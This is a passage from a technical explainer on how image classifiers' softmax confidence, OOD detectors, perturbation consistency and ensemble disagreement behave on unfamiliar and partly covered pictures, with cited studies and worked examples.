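Unfamiliar pictures tend to reduce both the size of the features and their alignment with any class's weights. A filter responds most strongly to one particular pattern, so pictures that contain few such patterns produce smaller features. When some of the patterns are present, they often occur in unusual combinations, which leaves the features poorly aligned and nearer the boundary between classes. Pearce and colleagues illustrated this by running more than 100 million random black-and-white pictures of 9 by 9 pixels through a digit classifier. The pictures with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but somewhat resembled that digit.

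How well confidence flags unfamiliar inputs also depends on how evenly the directions of the weights are spread. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the weights of a three-digit classifier in uneven directions, it still labelled about 99.5% of digits correctly, but its confidence was much worse at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

They also measured how much each cause contributes to the method's errors. Across five collections of pictures, entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 11.6 points below a perfect score. They attribute 4.2 of those points to unfamiliar pictures whose features fall in regions of high confidence and to inherently ambiguous training pictures. The other 7.4 points come from feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar picture produce almost the same features. No score based on the last layer can tell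 such pictures apart. In a separate test on other collections, a network already trained on ImageNet had an average AUROC of 0.995 and almost no overlap.

None of these tests used covered objects, so applying the explanation to covered objects is an inference. Hiding a horn's valves should shrink the features that respond to valves, and leaving an odd mixture of parts visible should turn the features away from the "French horn" direction. Either change would lower the confidence. But the edges of a cover can strongly activate early filters, so a covered picture could also have larger features than a clear one.

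### Reversion to the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's output moves towards one fixed answer as its inputs become less familiar. This is the answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore the input. For a softmax classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 0.1% each for 1,000 equally common classes.

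They tested this on eight datasets, including artificially damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, ImageNet classes as sketches and artistic renditions, furniture in different visual styles, blurred faces, skin lesions from different countries and written product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The score is the classifier's average probability for the right answer, which ranges from 0.5, if the two sets look the same, to 1. For the networks that predict probabilities, they used KL divergence to measure how far the outputs were from the constant answer. This distance generally shrank as the test sets became less familiar, both in convolutional networks and in a transformer for text.

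Kang and colleagues then found that when they rotated pictures or added noise, the signals in the later layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 became weaker, and a smaller part of each signal lay in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to. If the signal disappeared entirely, only the constants that each layer adds would determine the output. They calculated that output by setting the features of a late layer to zero, and it was close to the best constant answer. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

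Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this reversion toward a constant answer. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, the features grew and the output moved away from the constant answer. The same happened when they added impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) to faces in a network that estimates age. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when reversion will occur or how far it will go.

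A cover could plausibly produce either result. If it hides most of the object and adds few features of its own, the output may move towards an even split between the classes. If its edges or texture resemble something the network uses, its effect may be more like that of the impulse noise. We can't tell which will happen from how unusual the covered picture looks. A simple classifier could pick out photographs with the same grey square in a corner, even if the square hardly affected the labels the network gave them.

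When a softmax classifier reverts to its constant answer, its confidence falls but it doesn't abstain, because that answer consists only of named classes. Kang and colleagues trained another network to predict a reward of 1 for a correct CIFAR-10 label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the pictures, this network abstained increasingly often, while a standard classifier almost never did. The standard classifier could also answer "abstain", but that was never the correct answer in its training data, so its constant answer gave abstaining no probability.

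### The absence of familiar features

According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025), Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) holds that systems that seem to detect novelty are really detecting that familiar features are missing. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) points out that such systems can therefore miss something new in a picture if the network's features don't represent it. Sivaprasad and Fritz added a measure of how much of the picture the features left unexplained, and their method missed up to 40% fewer unusual pictures on difficult tests.

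If the hypothesis holds for covered pictures, which is again an inference, where a cover sits should matter more than how strange it looks. A square over the horn's valves and bell hides familiar features and should lower the confidence. The same square on the wall behind the player makes the picture just as unusual but hides nothing that supports "French horn", so the confidence may hardly change.

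Rabinowitz and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that many of the last layer's weights for each class are close to zero. The class's logit therefore barely reflects the corresponding features, even though they may show that a picture is unfamiliar. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 on familiar pictures and 8.14 on the highest-scoring unfamiliar ones, so the two groups are hard to separate. A score that also compared the features with the class's usual ones, both before and after weighting, averaged 0.65 on the familiar pictures and 0.37 on the unfamiliar ones.

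They also find that features for unknown objects are not consistently smaller or larger, so the shrinking that Pearce and colleagues and Kang and colleagues describe isn't a general rule. A tester with access to the network can check for shrinking by comparing the size of the last-layer features for the same photograph with and without the cover.

### When every picture gets the same label

If the logits become nearly equal, a tiny preference can decide every label. Suppose that a classifier has 1,000 classes, and that for heavily covered pictures all the logits are equal except that "maze" leads by 0.1. Its confidence is then

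$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + 999} = \frac{1.105}{1000.105} \approx 0.11\%$$

Every picture gets the label "maze", although its probability is barely above the 0.10% that an even split would give each class. A count of the labels would show the strongest possible skew, even though each label is a weak guess. The cover doesn't have to resemble a maze for this to happen. If the output reverts to the class shares in the training data, a logit lead of 0.1 needs only 1,105 training pictures of mazes for every 1,000 of each other class.

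The skew is this extreme only if the visible content has almost no effect. Suppose the content also shifts each logit by a normally distributed random amount. If the standard deviation is 0.02, "maze" still wins about 95% of the time. If it is 0.1, one of the other 999 classes usually gets a larger boost, and "maze" wins less than 2% of the time. A strong skew in real pictures therefore requires either very similar logits or a larger preference. The score of 0.084 for "kite" on random noise is an example of a larger preference, since it would require a lead of about 4.5 logits if the other 999 classes had equal logits.

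This could partly explain Jain and colleagues' skewed labels, since black patches might weaken the features of the visible parts without looking like a crossword puzzle. The next table lists measurements that distinguish a weak general preference from a cover that the network treats as an object.

| Measurement | A weak general preference decides | The cover counts as evidence for the class |
|---|---|---|
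| Confidence and margin | both low | low or high |
| Centred logit of the new label as the cover grows | hardly rises, while the original label's falls | rises |
| Small cover on the background, object in full view | original label stays, new label's logit hardly changes | new label's logit may rise noticeably |
| Another fill or outline that hides as much | usually the same label | the rise may shrink or disappear |
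| Blank picture without a cover | the same class may win | no reason for this class to win |

These predictions follow from the two accounts and still need testing on covered pictures. Both causes can also be present at once. A class with a slight general advantage needs a smaller logit increase from the cover to become the top prediction, so the size of that increase is more informative than the label.

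### What OOD detectors measure

An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs, often by applying a threshold to the confidence, the largest logit or the energy. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that such detectors have a basic flaw. A network can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may label it "truck" with high confidence.

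A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled those classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. A detector that measures distance from familiar features separated dogs from the three trained classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, using examples of both and the features of four larger networks trained on ImageNet. Even with this advantage, which a real detector wouldn't have, it couldn't fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong because the classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have done better. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the distance detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that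 helped with one unfamiliar set made the detector worse on others, so a tester can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar picture to expect.

Another problem with detectors based on logits is that they measure uncertainty about the label, and many ordinary ImageNet photographs produce uncertain labels because they show several objects. When Li and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish these photographs from pictures of classes missing from ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The detectors also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which produced about as much uncertainty as familiar photographs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

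Larger networks reduced these errors but did not remove them. Estimating model ignorance did not solve the problem either. In one experiment with such an estimate, detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse as the training data grew. More examples of familiar classes reduced doubt about how to separate them but provided no information about other kinds of picture.

Simple scores still do well on many standard tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly changes each picture to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Pearce and colleagues note that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common tests, and that methods designed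 to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. Li and colleagues describe the largest softmax probability as still highly competitive.

These successes are compatible with the criticism. Tests on unrelated pictures show that confidence is usually lower on pictures like those, but the dogs and striped textures show that it isn't guaranteed to be lower on a new kind of picture. Most of these tests didn't include covered objects, so a detector's published AUROC is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

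### An occluded dog is still a dog

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a picture can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the picture shows a class that isn't among the classifier's labels, so any label it gives is wrong. In a covariate shift, the picture looks different but the correct label stays the same, as when noise covers a photograph or someone draws a cat as a cartoon. A dog behind a fence is a covariate shift. It may be unlike any training picture, but "dog" is still the correct label, and a good classifier should give it if enough of the dog is visible.

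Detecting an unusual input and detecting a wrong label are different tasks, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested them separately. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the wrong labels had an average confidence of 80%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.87.

The two tasks can also conflict. A common way to improve OOD detection is to train the network on a set of unusual pictures, for which it should spread its probability evenly over the classes. When Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. If the unusual set included covered photographs, the network could likewise become less confident about dogs it would otherwise label correctly.

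Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 clear photographs and 60 of 100 covered ones. A detector that flags every covered photograph and no clear one has an AUROC of 1 for finding covered photographs. It flags 40 of the 50 wrongly labeled photographs, but it also flags 60 correctly labeled ones, so its AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones is 0.70. Among the covered photographs alone, that AUROC is 0.5, because the detector gives them all the same score.

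## Repeating the prediction with altered images and other models

The scores for the covered horn player don't show whether "notebook" would still score highest if the photograph were slightly brighter or if another network classified it. Testing this requires more predictions, which are worth making only if they add information that the first output lacks.

### Six mild changes to the picture

A label that changes when the picture rotates by two degrees looks less trustworthy than one that never changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether it really is. They ran each picture through a classifier unchanged, then with six small alterations: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They combined the results into a consistency score:

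$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

$S$ is the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and $D$ is the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.94, or 0.89.

Across 201 evaluations, confidence separated right labels from wrong ones better, on average, than the consistency score did in every family of models. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with only a new last layer fitted to each task, the AUROC was 0.876 for confidence and 0.819 for consistency, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). For vision transformers, it was 0.891 for confidence and 0.855 for consistency. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

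Label stability was least useful for confident predictions, where another check would help most. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as guessing, while the margin had an AUROC of 0.773. Labels can also be stable when confidence is low. One network whose last layer had trained for only 50 steps had an average confidence of 0.26 but a consistency score of about 0.94.

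Noisy pictures were an exception. When Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. The networks' average confidence on these pictures was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blur was the most useful alteration, and a score based on blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

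This gain did not transfer to other kinds of change. Kalita and Singh fitted a model to predict errors from consistency and confidence. On noisy pictures, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they fitted the model on labelled pictures with the same noise, and by 0.067 when they used other kinds of noise. Fitting it on blur, weather effects and other distortions gave a gain of only 0.002, which could easily be chance. When they fitted the model without blurred pictures and then tested it on them, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

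The six alterations did not include occlusion. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that change how an input looks from changes that remove information about the answer. A French horn should keep its label when the image is slightly brightened, but a bird may not keep its label when the tail that distinguishes it is hidden. A changed label is therefore a clearer sign of a problem when an image is brightened than when part of it is covered.

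A tester could still apply the six alterations to a photograph that is already covered. But a slight blur would leave a 71-pixel square almost intact, so the result for noise gives little reason to expect that blurring would expose a large cover. Changing the fill is more useful for finding out what caused the label, which is a separate question from whether the label is right.

### How far the logits must move

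Kalita and Singh use an inequality connecting a changed label with the margin to explain why consistency adds so little. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on the original picture and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits after an alteration. Its length, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose that class $w$ wins on the original picture and class $j$ overtakes it on the altered one. Class $w$ started at least $\gamma$ ahead, so class $j$ must gain at least that much on it:

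$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_w \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_w|$$

For any two numbers, the sum of their sizes is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The squares for $j$ and $w$ can't add up to more than the squares for all the classes, so

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With a margin of 3, the logit change must have a length of at least 3 / √2, or about 2.12, to flip the label. A change of exactly that length can do so only if the winner's logit falls by 1.5 and its closest rival's rises by 1.5, with every other logit unchanged. If only the winner's logit changes, it must fall by 3.

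A large change in the logits doesn't always change the label. For example, raising all 1,000 logits by 1 produces a change of length 31.6 but leaves the label the same. Subtracting the mean from each set of logits first removes such shifts, and the inequality still holds.

The proof holds for any alteration, including a cover. In the two invented photographs where a growing cover changed the prediction from "French horn" to "notebook", the margin started at 7, so the logits had to move by at least 4.95. They moved by 7.5 in photograph A, where the score for "French horn" fell, and by 9.0 in photograph B, where the score for "notebook" rose. The length of the change alone would not show which score changed.

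The original output already contains the margin, so stability can add information about errors only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to change by different amounts. Kalita and Singh tested this on clean pictures grouped by similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the logit change separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515. The change can be more informative for noisy pictures, because some of the original score comes from the noise, which blurring partly removes. It might also be more informative when the network treats a cover as an object, but their experiments did not test covers.

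### A certificate that the label won't flip

The tester can use the same inequality to certify that a new picture's label will probably survive the six alterations, without having to alter the picture. The tester first runs 1,000 unlabelled pictures through the network, unchanged and with each alteration. For each picture, the tester multiplies the length of the longest of the six logit changes by $\sqrt{2}$. For an error limit of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest result. The tester certifies a new picture if its margin exceeds this threshold.

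A certified label can flip only if the new picture's result is above the threshold. If the new picture is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration pictures, the chance of this is at most 50 / 1,001, or just under 5%, by the same argument that underlies conformal prediction sets.

Pictures are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for random draws from a single source, but not when one photograph is covered and the other 1,000 are clear. To certify the covered horn player's label, the tester would need calibration photographs with the same kind of cover.

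In 84 runs, the share of pictures that were certified and then flipped never exceeded the limit. With the limit at 5%, the method certified 23.2% of pictures on average. The network had labelled 98.9% of these correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs.

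The 5% limit is a share of all pictures, not just certified ones, so if a network certifies only 1.2% of pictures, the guarantee would hold even if every certified prediction flipped. In practice, only about 0.02% of all pictures had a certified prediction that flipped. Certification also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, so "notebook" could be stable and wrong.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

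A tester can also keep the picture the same and change the network. An ensemble usually consists of networks with the same design and training pictures but different random starting weights. If network $m$ gives the probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $M$ networks, the total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The sum is the average entropy of the members' outputs, and $I$ is their disagreement, which equals the average KL divergence of each member's output from $\bar{p}$. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents the usual interpretation, in which average member entropy measures ambiguity, meaning that the picture fits several classes, and disagreement measures model uncertainty, meaning that training did not determine how to classify the picture.

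The table shows three possible ensembles for a choice between "French horn" and "notebook". The entropies are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1.

| | All undecided | Half against half | All for "notebook" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities (horn / notebook) | all 50% / 50% | half 99% / 1%, half 1% / 99% | all 1% / 99% |
| Average output | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1% / 99% |
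| Total entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Average member entropy | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

An ensemble whose members are all undecided can have the same average output as one whose members give confident but opposite answers, so the tester has to check each member's output to tell them apart. In the first case, the visible evidence may fit both classes equally well, as when a bird's tail is hidden. In the second, the label depends on which network the tester happened to train. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain the two kinds of uncertainty.

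Comparing several networks can also change how a low confidence is interpreted. Fakour and colleagues give the example of ten networks that all assign a handwritten digit a probability of 0.3 for the same label. The confidence is low, but because the networks agree, there is little doubt about the 0.3 itself.

Disagreement depends on how fine the classes are. If half the members give "French horn" 99% and "trombone" 1%, and the other half do the opposite, the disagreement is again 0.92 bits. It drops to zero if each member's probabilities for brass instruments are added together first.

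### Does disagreement measure model ignorance?

The entropy formula is correct, but several studies dispute the usual interpretation of its parts. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that disagreement measures conflict rather than ignorance. If nothing is known about the probability of "notebook", every value from 0 to 1 might be treated as equally likely. The disagreement is then only 0.28 bits, while the average entropy is 0.72 bits. Two members that are certain of opposite answers give 1 bit of disagreement, although they have narrowed the probability to two values, 0 and 1.

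Some of their results don't fit the usual interpretation. They trained ensembles of ten networks on pictures of rectangles, then tested them on irregular polygons. The unfamiliar shapes should mainly have raised disagreement among the networks, but the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions also rose. When they reduced the resolution of digit pictures to about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply but disagreement stayed very low.

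Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the two parts, disagreement and average entropy, on ImageNet for twelve methods, including ensembles. The rank correlation between them was at least 0.78 for every method, so pictures with high disagreement usually had high average entropy too. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also less common in the training data, but the researchers estimate, using a related formula, that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

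*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports a better result for ensembles trained from scratch on ImageNet. Disagreement among the ensemble members gave a fairly clean estimate of model ignorance, although the estimate of ambiguity still responded to both ambiguity and ignorance. Mucsányi and colleagues started from already trained networks, which may have made their ensemble members more alike. This could explain part of the difference between the studies, but their methods also differed in other ways.

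Disagreement can also disappear while model ignorance remains. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an artificial problem where the answer depended on a hidden fact that the available data contained no information about. True model ignorance stayed at 0.53 bits during training, but disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 because all the networks learned to make the same uncertain predictions. When every member of an ensemble gives an uncertain prediction, the cause may therefore be model ignorance, even if the picture is clear enough for a better-trained model.

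Young also shows that disagreement between models can depend on an arbitrary setting, the scale of their random starting weights. When linear models have more weights than training examples and fit those examples exactly, doubling this scale quadruples the variance of their predictions on a new input whose output the training data don't fully determine. Ordinary image classifiers lie between these artificial cases, so the proofs don't show how large the problem is for them.

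Covering part of the picture makes the split even harder to interpret, because it both removes evidence and makes the picture unlike the training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar problem with brain scans. Poor image quality makes a scan more ambiguous, and can also increase disagreement if the programs respond differently to the unfamiliar quality.

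The interpretation of disagreement between the networks even depends on how the tester will use them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that if the tester will pick one network from the ensemble, disagreement reflects uncertainty about which one to pick. If the tester will always use the average output, there is no choice to make, and the same disagreement is part of the entropy of a single model, which people usually attribute to ambiguity.

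### When averaging helps

An ensemble can improve calibration even if its entropy can't be cleanly divided into separate kinds of uncertainty. Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the outputs of random groups of three networks, drawn from a pool that included several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. On pictures from new sources, the averaged outputs were better calibrated than those of the individual networks, with or without temperature scaling. The study didn't compare mixed groups with groups of a single design, so it doesn't show whether mixing architectures caused the improvement.

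The members need to differ for averaging to help much. Kalita and Singh also tested ensembles of five last layers that shared the rest of the network. Confidence in the averaged output separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single last layer. Lehmann and colleagues likewise averaged five last layers that used the same fixed features, which removed only part of the calibration error under cloud. If a cover distorts those features, every last layer receives the same distorted input.

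### Why similar models repeat the same mistake

Fully separate networks can also make the same mistake, because they learn from the same photographs and labels, and their shared design limits how they can process a cover. If flat grey rectangles in the training data mostly belong to computers, every network may learn to treat a grey square as evidence for "notebook". The ensemble would then give a wrong label with high confidence and no disagreement, as in the last column of the table.

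Suppose each of five networks labels 20% of covered horns "notebook". If their mistakes were independent, all five would make this mistake on only 0.03% of the photographs. If the same property of the cover caused every mistake, all five would make it on 20%. Agreement among the five is strong evidence only if there is reason to think their mistakes are independent.

Networks with the same design don't always rely on the same evidence. The pixels that Carter and colleagues selected for one ResNet18 were far less useful to another with different starting weights. If only one of five such networks predicts "notebook", the cause is probably something that network happened to learn. If all five predict it, the training data, the design or the picture itself is a more likely cause.

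### What another architecture adds

A network with a different architecture can help separate these causes. A convolutional network's early filters respond only to small areas, such as the edges of a cover, while a vision transformer's early layers can combine information from distant patches. Suppose five ResNets label the covered photograph "notebook" and a vision transformer trained on the same data labels it "French horn". The visible part is then enough for at least one model to give the right label, so missing evidence alone doesn't explain the ResNets' error. The transformer may still have relied on the player or the orchestra, and covering the whole horn would test this.

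If the transformer also predicts "notebook", the visible part may show a notebook, the cover may look like one, or both networks may have learned the same misleading association from their training data. The agreement rules out a cause that exists only in convolutional networks.

Kalita and Singh tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on retinal scans and found that both architectures gave consistent but often wrong labels. The networks labelled only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly, yet more than 90% of the altered copies kept their original label. One reason was that the training set had few examples of some conditions. Correcting the convolutional networks' scores for this imbalance removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency. Switching to another architecture would not remove errors that come from the training data.

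These results don't show how often networks of different architectures give the same wrong label under the same cover. A tester can measure this by running two such networks on the same covered photographs and counting the wrong labels they share. The comparison should use labels and probabilities rather than raw logits. Both networks also need the same painted cover, because dropping the transformer's hidden tokens instead would change the input as well as the architecture.

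If both architectures keep returning "notebook", a model trained on different pictures, such as CLIP with the same list of labels, is a better next choice than another ImageNet network. If CLIP recognises the horn, the first two models' shared training data become a more likely cause of the error, although CLIP's different training method could also explain the result.
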